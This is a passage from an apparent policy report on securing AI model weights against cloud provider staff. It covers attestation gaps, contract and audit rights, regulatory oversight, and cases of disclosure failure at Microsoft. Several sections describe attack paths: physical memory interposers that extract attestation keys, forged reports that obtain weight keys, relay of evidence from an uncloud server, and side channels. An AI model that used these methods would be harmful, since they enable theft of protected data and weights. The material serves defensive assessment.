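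Customers can run an independent verifier themselves, such as the open-source Trustee or Veraison, but these bring some risks of their own. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) explains that these verifiers need a separate plugin for each kind of evidence. Trustee, for example, treats an AMD report from Azure as a different format from one produced on an ordinary server, because Azure wraps it in vTPM data. The plugins run with the verifier's full privileges, so a bug in one could let an attacker falsify results for every platform. TrustMee runs each plugin in a sandbox and states in the result which plugin produced it.

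An outside verifier can take over the checking from the provider, but the software being checked still includes the provider's own. Scopelliti and colleagues found that third-party services could not raise any of the study's scores, because the services had to work with the same closed firmware and vTPMs as everyone else.

### The CENSUS test on Google Cloud

In early 2025, CENSUS had preview access to Google Cloud machines that combined Intel TDX with NVIDIA H100 GPUs. It tried to verify the whole chain for an AI workload, from the processor to the GPU, and sent its report to Google and Intel for comment.

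| Component | What CENSUS could verify |
|---|---|
| Intel's program that signs TDX reports | Rebuilt from source, with a matching measurement |
| The customer's kernel and start-up options | Matched a value calculated in advance |
| Google's virtual firmware | Matched using Google's tool, but without source code |
| Intel's TDX module | No official way to rebuild it and compare the result |
| NVIDIA's driver | Not covered by the GPU's report |

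In 2024, Scopelliti and colleagues could find no reference measurement from Google for the firmware. The customer can now detect firmware that differs from Google's release, which would expose an operator who replaced it on one server. This check would not reveal a back door in Google's official release.

An altered driver could leak the key to the encrypted GPU session even if the GPU's own firmware is correct and passes attestation. CENSUS therefore recommends measuring the driver as part of the virtual machine's file system. A developer who wants to protect weights on a GPU needs attestation level AL4.

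The team also had to join the two kinds of evidence by hand, because Intel's combined check did not yet work on Google Cloud. Their server created a certificate and put its hash in the processor's report. They then requested the GPU evidence over a connection secured with the same certificate, so both pieces of evidence came from the same virtual machine.

While testing Intel's verification service, CENSUS found a bug and reported it to Intel. CENSUS thought the bug was a mistake rather than malicious, but concluded that customers should compare the service's signed verdict with the original attestation report. A customer who reads only the verdict is trusting an online service instead of the hardware.

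CENSUS concluded that attestation and isolation generally worked as intended. Its findings suggest that a skilled team could rule out most software-based tampering by an individual operator, but the team would still rely on Google for the firmware and on Intel and NVIDIA for their parts. Six months later, however, the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, called verification of the full start-up chain "impossible to perform on current cloud offerings for confidential VMs".

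### People who can touch the server

Memory encryption protects data from someone who removes a memory module and reads it elsewhere. It is much weaker against someone who puts a small circuit board between the processor and the memory and observes or alters the traffic while the server runs. Researchers published three such attacks in 2025, called TEE.fail, WireTap and Battering RAM.

Rezabek and colleagues report that recent physical attacks extracted attestation keys from Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an older technology that protects single programs. The attacks also affect TDX, because SGX programs sign TDX's reports. The WireTap and Battering RAM attacks worked on servers with DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail, which cost under $1,000, worked on the newer DDR5. Battering RAM and TEE.fail also broke protections on AMD's SEV-SNP.

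TEE.fail and WireTap exploit encryption that produces the same ciphertext whenever the processor writes the same value to the same address. An attacker who records the traffic can recognise repeated values and gradually work out a secret key as a program uses it.

An operator with a stolen attestation key can get the weights without breaking into the developer's virtual machine. They can run an ordinary server, write a report containing the expected measurements and their own public key, and sign it with the stolen key. The developer's verifier would accept the report and send the weight key. Adding a GPU would not expose the fraud, because a genuine H100 would return a genuine report. The operator would control the driver at the other end of the GPU's encrypted connection and could read the weights there.

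Without access to the server the developer rents, an attacker could buy another with the right processor, extract its key in private and use the key to impersonate a machine in the cloud. A developer could guard against this by accepting reports only from particular chips, but would need a trustworthy list of the chips in the provider's data centres. Apple keeps a public ledger of this kind for the Google hardware in Private Cloud Compute.

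Intel and AMD both exclude these attacks from what their products are meant to withstand, and NVIDIA also says its design does not cover physical attacks. The companies built the technology for clouds, where they expect an attacker to control the host's software but expect the data centre to keep attackers away from the hardware. Speed is another reason. ANSSI notes that Intel dropped memory integrity protection from a later version of SGX to improve performance and let programs change their memory while running.

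This exclusion applies to some of the people who matter most to a customer worried about operators. Technicians replace memory modules as part of their job, and installing an extra board takes only a little longer than an ordinary repair. An engineer with only remote access can't install one. Attestation therefore narrows the group who could steal weights to people who can handle the servers or get a key from another chip. The customer has to rely on badge records, cameras and rules against working on a server alone, which an auditor can examine but an attestation report does not cover.

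ANSSI concludes that confidential computing is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who makes targeted, active attacks. It advises customers who distrust their provider to find one they trust or to use dedicated hardware in a building they control. It still recommends turning on confidential computing in most cases, because it makes other attacks harder. That advice seems right for most companies, but an AI developer whose weights interest a foreign intelligence service cannot assume that attackers will forgo a technique that costs less than $1,000.

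### Where the chip is

Physical attacks would matter less if customers could confirm that a processor was in a well-guarded data centre. A standard attestation report identifies a genuine chip and its software, but not the building. At most, it may identify the cloud provider. For example, AMD reserves a set of signing keys for each participating provider, and AWS's machines use one of these instead of a key tied to a single chip.

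The gap lets a dishonest service operator relay evidence from a server kept elsewhere. Suppose a start-up tells its users that it runs their prompts in confidential virtual machines on a well-known cloud. It could instead keep the protected server in its own office, where its staff can attach equipment to the memory. It would pass users' challenges to this server and return genuine reports. The users would see the right software on a genuine chip, but they couldn't tell that the cloud company wasn't guarding the server.

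Rezabek and colleagues designed Data Center Execution Assurance to expose this. It binds the processor's report to evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) certified by the cloud provider, a combination they call a Proof of Cloud. The TPM may be a physical chip in the server or a virtual one that the provider runs.

The difficulty is proving that both pieces of evidence come from the same machine. Otherwise, someone could cheat by combining a TDX report from the office server with a TPM statement from a cheap virtual machine rented from the cloud. In the design, software inside the confidential virtual machine links the two cryptographically. Both TDX and the TPM also measure the virtual firmware, its settings, the kernel and the applications, and a verifier rejects the pair if the measurements disagree.

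The team built a prototype on whole Intel servers rented from Google Cloud. On these servers, the physical TPM also measures the host's firmware and hypervisor, so the verifier gets some evidence about the layer beneath the virtual machine. The team also formally proved that the design works even if all the host's software is malicious. The design does not yet work with AMD's chips, which lack the registers for measuring software after launch.

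The proof does not cover a malicious provider. The provider certifies the TPMs and guards the servers, and the researchers treat it as a neutral party that would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain by attacking its own machines. This is a reasonable view of a large company's interests, but it does not account for a technician who takes a bribe or acts under threat. NCC's argument about the motives of AWS staff has the same gap.

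How useful a Proof of Cloud is therefore depends on whom the customer distrusts. It would help the start-up's users, who may trust Google's data centres much more than the start-up's office. An AI developer who rents directly from Google already expects the server to be in a Google data centre. The proof would stop someone from quietly moving the workload elsewhere, but the developer would still have to trust Google's technicians.

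### What the host can infer or influence

An operator who controls the hypervisor can still learn from side channels, which are indirect signals such as which parts of memory a confidential virtual machine uses and how long each step takes. ANSSI describes attacks in which the host pauses the virtual machine after every instruction or reads the processor's performance counters to detect patterns. Chip makers do not claim to have closed all these channels.

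Side channels usually leak small amounts of data, which makes them a poor way to steal hundreds of gigabytes of weights, but they could leak the key that decrypts the weights, which may be only 32 bytes long. An operator who has already copied the encrypted file from disk would need only that key to read the weights.

The host can also try to make the virtual machine misbehave. Operating systems normally trust their hardware, but in a cloud the host supplies much of the virtual machine's apparent hardware. Researchers have changed what software inside a virtual machine did next by sending unexpected interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop and deal with an event, from the hypervisor. Customers need a kernel that treats interrupts, device data and hardware descriptions from the host as possible attacks. ANSSI warns that this takes expert knowledge and that ordinary disk images may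 not include the defences.

Software included for convenience can give provider staff a simpler way in. Many cloud images include a program that configures the machine when it first starts, using instructions from the provider's systems. Scopelliti and colleagues mention cloud-init and Azure's Linux agent, which can install software or change who can log in. Such a program could match its expected measurement and still follow an instruction to add an operator's login. The researchers recommend that customers check the instructions before the program acts on them, or remove software they don't need.

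NVIDIA's list of threats outside its design also includes malicious disk images from the model's owner, flaws in the software that runs the model, and applications that log users' data. A cloud operator could exploit any of these, even if it didn't cause them. For instance, if the model software had a flaw that let a visitor run commands, an operator could use it over the network like anyone else.

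### Keeping the service running

Operators can still switch off the server, block its network connection or refuse to start the virtual machine, so NVIDIA says the customer has to trust them for availability.

Keeping the weight key out of the provider's control may make outages more likely. If an independent service releases the key, the model cannot start when that service, the cloud or the connection between them fails. CENSUS describes an alternative in which the virtual machine creates its own disk key and locks it to the vTPM, which releases it only if the machine starts with the same software. This needs no outside service, but nobody outside can revoke the key. Scopelliti and colleagues found in 2024 that the vTPMs on AWS and Google Cloud ran in the hypervisor, so using this method there would leave the disk key with the provider's software.

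## Contract promises and audit rights

Even with attestation, a customer has to trust the provider's software and the technicians who work in its data centers. A contract can give the provider a reason to keep its promises about both, and it may let the customer send someone to check.

### What AWS, Microsoft and Google promise

AWS makes the clearest promise about operators in Section 96 of its Service Terms, last updated in May 2026. The section states that "AWS personnel do not have access to Your Content" on Nitro-based EC2 machines and have "no technical means or APIs" for reading, copying or changing it. It also covers encrypted network disks attached to those machines, and states that AWS always authorises and logs the commands that operators run. In the statement that Global Security Mag reprinted, AWS said its Service Terms apply to anyone who uses AWS, so customers get this promise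 without negotiating for it.

The promise in Section 96 covers only the machine and its encrypted disks, but AI developers often keep weights in a storage service before loading them onto a machine. Elsewhere, the AWS Customer Agreement applies, in which AWS promises not to access or use content "except as necessary to maintain or provide the Services" or to comply with the law. That exception could allow an engineer to open a customer's file during a repair. The Service Terms also let AWS store and use content from a few monitoring services to develop its products, unless the customer opts out. One of these services is a malware scanner, which keeps the files it flags.

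Microsoft's and Google's standard data-protection terms are closer to this general rule than to Section 96. Both companies promise to process customers' data only on the customer's instructions, which include running and supporting the service, and to limit access to staff who need it. A Microsoft engineer can therefore read a customer's data during an approved repair without breaking that promise, while an AWS engineer who did the same on a Nitro host would contradict Section 96.

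Customers can't assume that a provider's marketing is part of the contract. The AWS agreement supersedes earlier statements on the same subject. AWS (2026) extended its confidentiality claim to AI accelerators in conference slides, but Section 96 does not mention accelerators. The natural reading is that weights on a machine's GPU are content on that machine, but a developer who depends on this reading should ask AWS to put it in writing.

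### What a customer could recover

Section 96 of the Service Terms describes AWS's system rather than promising what AWS will do. This could matter in court, because the Customer Agreement supplies the services "as is" and disclaims any warranty that content will be secure. The Service Terms override the Customer Agreement where the two conflict, so a customer has a reasonable argument that Section 96 still applies despite the disclaimer. AWS can also change its terms by posting a new version, and leaves it to customers to check for changes.

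Proving a theft by provider staff is harder. If a developer's weights turned up on a file-sharing site, the developer would have to show in an ordinary civil claim that AWS staff probably took them. One of the developer's own employees or a hacker with a stolen password could also have copied the file, and AWS accepts no responsibility for unauthorised access to a customer's account unless its own breach caused it. The best evidence would be operator logs, badge data and records of what software ran on the host, all of which AWS holds. A court can order AWS to produce them, but the developer first needs enough evidence to bring a credible claim. If the thief never publishes the weights, the developer may not know they were stolen.

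A developer that won a claim against AWS would recover little under the standard terms. They cap AWS's liability at what the customer paid for the service concerned in the previous 12 months, and they exclude the value of the customer's content, lost profits and lost customers. If a developer spends $40 million a year on GPU machines and loses weights that cost $500 million to produce, its claim is capped at $40 million and can't include the $500 million or the sales it loses to a rival running the same model. That might leave only the cost of investigating the theft. If the developer had rented the machines for only one month, the cap would be that month's bill.

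Some legal systems don't let a company limit its liability for deliberate wrongdoing, and the AWS agreement limits liability only as far as the law allows. But a court might not treat a rogue engineer's theft as the company's own act. Microsoft's and Google's standard agreements also cap liability at roughly a year's fees. Microsoft's removes the cap for breaches of confidentiality, except those involving customer data. Large AI developers usually negotiate their own contracts, which outsiders rarely see, and may get better terms.

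Damages are therefore a small part of the deterrent. A proven breach would cost AWS much more in lost business, and a consumer-protection agency could treat a false statement in its terms as deceptive. AWS has good reason to keep its engineers out and to check that Section 96 is true before publishing it. But the customer learns nothing new from Section 96 about what an engineer can do. The same AWS slides list the Service Terms as an "enforcement layer" alongside hardware and software. This overstates what a contract does, because hardware can stop an engineer from reading memory, while a contract helps only after someone discovers that an engineer has read it.

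The terms also prohibit some ways of checking what AWS staff can access. EC2 customers waive any right of physical access to AWS's servers, and the Customer Agreement forbids reverse engineering. The restrictions apply even to Outposts, which are AWS servers installed in a customer's own building. The customer secures the room but may not open or alter the equipment, which AWS warns may contain tamper monitoring.

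### The right to audit under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when a provider processes personal data on a customer's behalf. Under Article 28(3)(h), their contract must require the provider to supply all the information needed to show that it is meeting its obligations. The contract must also require the provider to allow and contribute to audits, including inspections, by the customer or an auditor the customer appoints.

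A customer who asks one of the hyperscalers for an audit normally gets SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates. Their standard data-processing addenda have handled requests for more in different ways:

| Provider | How the customer normally audits | What happens if the customer wants more |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | By instructing AWS to have its own outside auditors do the work and share their report | The customer can ask in writing to change the instruction. If AWS refuses, the customer may end the contract |
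| Microsoft | By reading reports from auditors whom Microsoft chooses and pays | If the reports can't reasonably meet the customer's legal needs, the two sides agree on the scope, timing, evidence and fees of a further audit by an independent firm |
| Google | By reviewing Google's reports and certificates | Where privacy law requires it, the customer or an independent auditor may inspect. Google can charge its reasonable costs and reject an unsuitable auditor, such as a competitor |

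AWS's arrangement is the most restrictive, because customers exercise a right to inspect AWS by asking AWS to arrange the inspection. A company with years of data on the platform would find it expensive to leave over a refused audit. Customers who send personal data outside Europe may be in a stronger position, because AWS's terms for many such transfers incorporate the European Commission's standard clauses. These allow audits at reasonable intervals or when there are signs of non-compliance, and may include visits to the provider's premises. Customers may consider the provider's certificates when deciding whether to audit, but they don't have to accept them in place of an audit.

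A customer has the best case for a further audit when it can point to a gap in the reports. For example, a SOC 2 report might exclude the data centre the customer uses, or contain no control covering whether operators can read memory. A security incident would also justify a request, as would signs that staff have read data, though such signs are much harder to find.

AI developers face a further obstacle because the GDPR covers personal data, which usually doesn't include model weights. Users' prompts often are personal data, so if the same hosts process the prompts and hold the weights, a developer could request an audit of operator access to the prompts and also learn about access to the weights.

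### Stronger rights for banks and insurers

Financial firms have stronger rights under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Article 30 sets terms for their contracts with technology suppliers. When a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm, an auditor it appoints and its supervisor unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. They may copy relevant documents on site if the documents are critical to the provider's operations. The provider must cooperate fully, and other terms may not impede these rights.

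A bank therefore needs additional terms for such a service, because AWS's ordinary terms include a waiver of physical access. However, if an inspection would affect other customers' rights, DORA lets the bank and the provider agree on another way to give the bank the assurance it needs.

Supervisors have also discouraged banks from leaving the checking to the provider's auditors. Under the European Banking Authority's (EBA) 2019 outsourcing guidelines, banks may use certificates and audit reports, but for critical functions they should not rely on these alone over time. A bank should check that a report covers the systems and controls it cares about, be able to ask for a wider scope, and keep its right to carry out its own audit. In September 2026, the EBA published final guidelines on managing third-party risk (SAFE, 2026). *EU banking regulator issues new TPRM guidelines for large banks,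 FS firms* (Hodge, 2026) describes their purpose as helping large banks cope if an important supplier fails.

In the United States, a public-private group has produced a comparable but voluntary guide to contracts between financial firms and cloud providers (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). The 21-page guide covers 16 subjects, beginning with audits by the firms and their regulators. Banks can use it in negotiations, but a provider is free to refuse.

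Some of the European rights may apply indirectly to AI models. If a bank used an outside company's model for a critical function, it would have to consider the cloud service the model runs on. In some cases, EU rules on subcontracting extend the bank's audit rights to subcontractors. The bank could then ask about the machines holding the model's weights, although its purpose would be to protect its own operations.

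### How a pooled audit works

Few banks have enough specialists to audit a hyperscaler alone. Many share the work through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group (CCAG), a non-profit association of regulated financial firms in Europe. Members agree on a scope and method and divide the effort, according to *Pooled audits*, BrightTALK's introduction to a discussion with participants from Commerzbank. The group had 39 members, including banks and insurers, when it audited Google Cloud in 2020, and it worked entirely remotely because of the pandemic, by Google's account (Urbas, 2021).

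The group audits AWS every year, and the 2023 audit was AWS's fifth. AWS reports that the 2024 audit ran from February to December, with all fieldwork done on site at one location in Europe and one in North America. The auditors examined selected services and company-wide controls. Topics included privileged users, system changes, API security, staff hiring and departures, and AWS's ability to investigate incidents.

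The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a catalogue of controls called the Cloud Controls Matrix. Its fourth version has 197 controls, several of which directly concern provider staff. One covers whether customers can take part in approving high-risk privileged access, where that applies. Another covers who can alter or switch off the logs. Both are useful, but a provider could satisfy them while its engineers still had a way to read customer data.

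Unlike SOC 2 auditors and architecture reviewers, who work for the provider, CCAG's auditors come from the customers. They therefore have less reason to avoid an awkward finding, and they can pursue questions the provider would not have chosen. They still depend on the provider for documents, interviews and entry to the building.

The public learns almost nothing about what the auditors find. AWS announced that it had "successfully" completed the 2024 audit, which does not necessarily mean it passed. The announcement includes a statement from the audit's coordinators praising AWS's cooperation and "commitment to transparency", but it contains no findings and doesn't list the services or controls that the auditors tested. An AI developer can conclude that European banks asked AWS about privileged access in 2024, but not how AWS answered.

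Other groups have begun to run pooled audits too. In January 2025, WCIT, a London guild for the technology profession, announced its first pooled cloud audit, which it carried out with the accounting firm Grant Thornton for UK and global banks (WCIT, 2025). An AI developer would find it difficult to join such a group, since CCAG membership is for regulated financial firms.

### Whether anyone has tested access to hosts

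There is no public evidence that any audit under a customer's contractual rights, pooled or otherwise, has tested whether operators can read customer data on a hyperscaler's hosts. AWS's account of the 2024 audit mentions how privileged users are managed but doesn't mention any attempt to get into a host. Auditors may have made such an attempt and kept the result confidential.

Auditors could test a provider's claim that staff access is impossible by renting a virtual machine, putting a long random number in its memory and asking the provider's most privileged engineers to retrieve it with every tool they have, including emergency ones. If an engineer succeeded, the claim would be false. Failure would only weakly support the claim, because the engineers might not know every route or might not try very hard.

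The auditors could learn more by checking the logs afterwards. They would know when each attempt took place, so they could see whether the provider had recorded it. If all of 20 attempts appeared, they could be 95% confident that the logs missed fewer than about 14% of attempts of that kind, since

$$0.86^{20} \approx 0.05.$$

An ordinary sample of log entries can't provide this. The result would apply only to the routes the engineers tried, and a thief would look for a different one.

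### Why providers limit inspection

Providers have reasonable arguments for keeping most customers out. One is that their buildings and systems serve many companies, so a visitor who looks through operator logs or watches an engineer at work could see other customers' names or details of their faults. DORA provides for alternative forms of assurance to address this difficulty.

The number of customers also makes individual inspections impractical. If 1,000 financial firms each spent two weeks a year inspecting the same provider, about 38 inspections would be under way at any time, and engineers would spend much of their time answering the same questions. Inspections also create security risks. Any visitor to a data hall could attach a device to a server, and a detailed account of the emergency tools would help an attacker.

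The customers' best reply to the argument about numbers is that they have already pooled their audits. They believe they still need inspections because regulated firms can't simply take a supplier's word. The European Banking Federation's *Cloud auditing* (2022) calls cloud computing essential for banks but insists that they adopt it in full compliance with the rules. *Securing NIS2, DORA compliance in the cloud supply chain* (Liber, 2026) finds that companies that rent finished software over the internet often can't see much of their suppliers' security controls, which makes it harder to assess risk meaningfully.

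Confidentiality is a weaker reason to refuse a narrow test than a general tour. Auditors trying to read their own random number need only a host with no other customer on it and the log entries for their own attempts. The security argument doesn't rule out every outsider either, since AWS gave NCC Group's consultants access to engineers and internal documents and could offer the same to auditors whom customers choose. Providers have a stronger case for not giving every small customer this access, but a hospital or an AI start-up then has to rely on somebody else's inspection.

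### Direct oversight of critical providers

A public authority can inspect on behalf of many firms at once. DORA gave this task to the EU's three authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets. On 18 November 2025, they published a list of 19 technology suppliers they had designated as critical to the financial system. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that the list includes AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026) names the EBA as lead overseer for all 19.

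The overseers first assess each provider's risks and draw up a plan, then carry out examinations and issue recommendations, according to EIOPA, the insurance authority. A joint examination team, with staff from the EU authorities and national supervisors, works on each provider. It can demand information, open general investigations and inspect premises, according to *DORA*, a summary by the Austrian regulator FMA. A provider that obstructs this work risks a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months.

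These powers are stronger than a customer's, but they don't let the overseers order changes. A provider can decline to follow a recommendation if it explains why. The overseers can then make its refusal public, as GRC Report's *Supervisors Outline DORA Oversight Playbook* notes. As a last resort, national supervisors can require financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service, though this would be hard to do with a hyperscaler that hundreds of banks depend on.

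Geography also limits what regulators can inspect. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control regulators will gain over cloud providers, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. The engineers who write and maintain a hypervisor may work in the United States, and DORA permits inspections outside the EU only under certain conditions, including the provider's consent and no objection from the country's own authorities. The EU authorities signed a cooperation agreement with their British counterparts in January 2026, but it doesn't help with engineers in the United States.

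The European Supervisory Authorities set up the examination teams by the end of 2025 and planned the first full oversight cycle for 2026. Their work programme, *Programma di lavoro ESAs 2026* (2025), provided for initial examinations that might lead to recommendations. By early December 2026, no findings about operator access at any of the three hyperscalers were public. The overseers met in Paris that month to discuss how the regime was working, and Business Quarter's report of the meeting mentions no inspection results.

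Banks remain responsible for their own checks in the meantime. According to IBM, the European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, has planned on-site inspections of how banks manage third-party risk and a detailed review of their dependence on cloud providers. Because the inspectors visit the bank and not the provider, they can find out whether the bank asked about operator access but can't verify the provider's answer.

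AI developers may soon come under the same oversight. Officials at the Paris meeting expected specialist AI companies to meet the criteria for designation in future, and some of these companies have shown interest. Anthropic and OpenAI are not on the current list of designated companies. A supplier can also apply to join the list for a fee of €50,000, and the authorities must answer within six months. Designation would subject an AI developer to examination, but would not give it a right to see what the overseers had found at the cloud provider that holds its weights.

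## What providers disclose about staff access

Most customers have neither a bank's audit rights nor a regulator's power to demand documents. Much of what they know about the people who run their cloud comes from the provider itself. Some of these disclosures are easier to test than others. This table puts the most testable first:

| Disclosure | What a customer can test | What would expose a false or incomplete statement |
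|---|---|---|
| Records of staff access | Whether entries match the customer's own support cases | A visit the customer knows about that left no entry |
| Incident notices | Whether the dates and accounts match the customer's own logs | Signs of access that the notice leaves out |
| Answers to direct questions | Whether an answer agrees with the contract and earlier answers | An internal document or an employee's account that contradicts it |
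| Lists of suppliers and support locations | Whether a company or country is on the list | Proof that an unlisted company, or staff in an unlisted country, did the work |
| Security white papers | Very little, unless they make specific claims about the design | An examination of the code or the running system |

White papers come last because many of their statements are too vague to be proved false. "Strict access controls," for example, could describe almost any arrangement. A specific claim is more useful, such as AWS's claim that nobody can log in to a Nitro host, but a customer needs an outside reviewer to check it. Apple publishes software for Private Cloud Compute that lets outsiders make that kind of check themselves.

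Incident notices cover only what the provider has noticed and regards as an incident, so they leave out an engineer opening a customer's file during an approved repair. Customers sometimes notice an intrusion first. According to ProPublica, Chinese state hackers stole emails from the US commerce secretary and other officials through Microsoft's government cloud in 2023. State Department staff spotted the intrusion in their own logs and alerted Microsoft. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board criticised Microsoft for taking months to correct a public explanation that it knew was inaccurate. Logs like the State Department's record who opens a mailbox, so they would not show an operator reading memory through the hypervisor.

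### Access records and missing entries

Google Cloud's Access Transparency logs record the reason each time Google staff access a customer's content. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox requires an engineer to ask the customer for approval before accessing their content.

A customer can check such a log against events it already knows about. Suppose it opens ten support cases that each require an engineer to look at its data, and the log shows nine accesses. Either the tenth access never happened or it was left out of the log, and the customer can ask Google which. But an engineer who decides to copy a model's weights doesn't open a support case, so the customer has no reason to expect an entry.

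Let *A* be every occasion on which staff accessed the data, and *L* the occasions in the log. By matching entries to support cases, the customer can gather evidence that

$$L \subseteq A,$$

which means that the log contains no invented visits. The customer really wants to know whether $A \subseteq L$, meaning that the log contains every visit. It can't check this, because apart from the visits it asked for, it learns about *A* only through *L*. Evidence that the log is complete has to come from somewhere else, such as a review showing that staff have no route to the data that bypasses the log.

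Google and Microsoft also say openly that some access falls outside these tools. As of 2025, Google's documentation excluded:

- access that the law forbids Google to disclose;
- access by Google staff to whom the customer has granted permission, which goes in a different log;
- queries that don't target one customer's content, such as the average size of records across many customers' databases;
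- routine automated jobs.

Microsoft's Azure documentation said that engineers could bypass Lockbox in emergencies that fell outside Microsoft's normal procedures. They might also see customer data by accident, for example while capturing network traffic to find a fault. Legal demands for data don't go through Lockbox. In Section 96, AWS promises to log operators' commands, but doesn't promise to show customers the log.

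The emergency exclusion matters most for model weights. Providers need a way to repair a system when the usual tools fail, and an engineer using it may have unusually broad access. Customers should ask whether the provider will tell them about such access, and how soon afterwards.

### Scottish policing's questions to Microsoft

Providers publish lists of their subprocessors, the term in data-protection law for companies that a provider hires to handle customers' personal data. A list for all customers may not show which companies will handle a particular customer's data, or from where.

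Police Scotland had this problem while preparing to move email and files to Microsoft 365, Microsoft's cloud office software. In November 2024, it asked Microsoft for a map of where its data would travel and for details of the subprocessors. Microsoft sent extracts from its standard terms and links to its public portal. On several legal requirements, Microsoft replied that it was "up to Scottish Policing to assess whether these requirements are met". The Scottish Police Authority (2025), which signs contracts for the force, released the correspondence in response to a freedom-of-information request.

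The authority found ten places on Microsoft's list, including China, India and Serbia, that the UK had not recognised as having adequate data protection. Microsoft would not say whether staff in any of them would handle Scottish police data. Computer Weekly later reported that the data could end up in more than 100 countries.

In March 2025, Microsoft also refused to share its contracts with subprocessors or its assessments of the risks of sending data abroad. It said these documents were confidential and that the law did not require it to disclose them. It added that the police could make their own assessment using the extensive information it had published.

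In one question about staff access, the police asked Microsoft to confirm that changes made within the system would not reveal the data in files. Microsoft replied in May and explained how it disguises personal data in system logs, but did not say whether engineers could see inside files. It answered other questions clearly. Microsoft said that it gives no government its encryption keys, and that UK customers could not use the scheme that keeps European customers' data and technical support within Europe.

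Microsoft offered to change the contract to confirm that it had completed a risk assessment for transfers of personal data out of the UK, but the police still could not read the assessment. The authority had reason to want the documents themselves, because a written assurance might have hidden the problems it found in an earlier project on sharing digital evidence. In that project, it required the supplier, Axon, to show its paperwork, and discovered that Axon had no UK transfer agreement and that some of its other contract clauses were unsigned or older than the law they were supposed to satisfy.

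The police had not made full use of what they had. In May 2025, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, told the authority that its risk assessment did not examine Microsoft's contractual commitments and gave too little detail on the available security measures. One of these measures was Lockbox, which the police had heard would slow down repairs.

The Scottish Police Authority still rated several of the risks as high in June. Its data-protection lead had noted that other public bodies had used the software for years without apparent harm, and had suggested letting Police Scotland make the final decision. According to the authority's *FOI 2025/26-081* (2025), it sent the ICO an updated assessment in September and received a reply in October.

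### The escort arrangement in Microsoft's security plan

The US Defense Department had much more leverage over Microsoft than the Scottish police did, and it received a detailed security plan. ProPublica obtained a copy of the version dated 28 February 2025 and reported that it ran to 125 pages. About two-thirds of the way through, several paragraphs headed "Escorted Access" said that a screened operator would escort any unscreened staff who needed to enter the government cloud.

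The plan left out the foreign engineers and the fact that their escorts could be contractors from a staffing company. Even if every sentence about escorts was accurate, an official could easily have pictured them supervising a new American employee waiting for a background check, and missed the most important fact, that the engineers were foreign.

The department's IT agency reviewed and accepted the plan. John Sherman, a former chief information officer at the department, said he had not known about digital escorts and blamed the failure on "not asking the perfect question to the vendor". That seems too generous to Microsoft, because the department's citizenship rule gave the company good reason to know that its engineers' nationality mattered.

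Microsoft said the government had approved the arrangement. The company said it had demonstrated the escort process to its paid assessor, Kratos, but not directly to federal officials. Kratos said its job was to determine whether "security controls are documented accurately". It did not answer when ProPublica asked whether its assessors knew that unscreened staff could include foreigners. An assessor could confirm that a screened person escorted every session, as the plan specified, without asking which country the engineer was in.

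The practice became public after a ProPublica reporter saw a LinkedIn comment about it and called the man who wrote it, Tom Schiller. Schiller had worked with a Microsoft contractor and had seen the arrangement firsthand. The reporting team then searched the US patent office's site for "Microsoft" and "escort" and found patents on the process, according to Slashdot's *How Microsoft's 'Little Workaround' Created a Major Threat to America's Defense Department*. The patents were public, but only someone who already suspected the practice would have known what to search for.

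Microsoft announced its policy change within days of the first article, but it would not tell ProPublica whether engineers in other foreign countries would replace those in China or whether it would keep using escorts. It also confirmed that it had a similar arrangement in GCC, a government cloud used by other federal agencies.

In July 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a post quoted by ProPublica that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access the Defense Department's systems. In August, his office told ProPublica that escorted foreign engineers might still be acceptable for some infrastructure work, depending on their country, if they had "view-only" access. That limit would help prevent sabotage, but engineers could still steal secrets they were able to view. Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica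 investigation* (2025) reports that in September the department banned its suppliers from using China-based staff on its systems. This ban was narrower than the one Hegseth had called for in July.

### Federal reviewers and GCC High

Reviewers from the federal government's FedRAMP programme had asked Microsoft much more precise questions about GCC High, a version of its office software for highly sensitive government data. In a review that began in 2020, they asked for data flow diagrams, which show the route data takes between servers and where the system encrypts and decrypts it. The diagrams would also help a customer concerned about staff access, because staff who can access a point where the system decrypts data may be able to read it.

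According to ProPublica, Microsoft said the request was too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with email alone. Months later, Microsoft sent a white paper that described its encryption strategy but not where encryption and decryption took place. Members of the FedRAMP team said Amazon and Google routinely provided this kind of detail.

By October 2023, the reviewers had spent 480 hours on the product and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft, but still had no adequate diagrams. FedRAMP ended the review. A new director restarted it in 2024 with a different team. That team reviewed only two of the product's many services and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

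FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, largely because agencies were already using it. The authorisation came with conditions and a cover report warning of unknown risks. An agency that saw only the authorised status would not have known how much the reviewers had been unable to check.

Microsoft said it had provided "comprehensive documentation" and had never received the team's negative findings. John Bergin, its main contact for the review, conceded that the company's diagrams always lacked something but said FedRAMP had no standard for drawing them. That is a fair complaint about the format, but it doesn't explain why Microsoft could not show where its email service decrypts messages, especially since FedRAMP had given it a template.

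A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that two of Microsoft's paid assessors, Coalfire and Kratos, privately admitted in 2020 that they struggled to get the information they needed. Kratos stands by its official assessment and denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. Coalfire did not respond to written questions. If the reviewer is right, the assessors privately told the government about difficulties that they left out of their formal reports.

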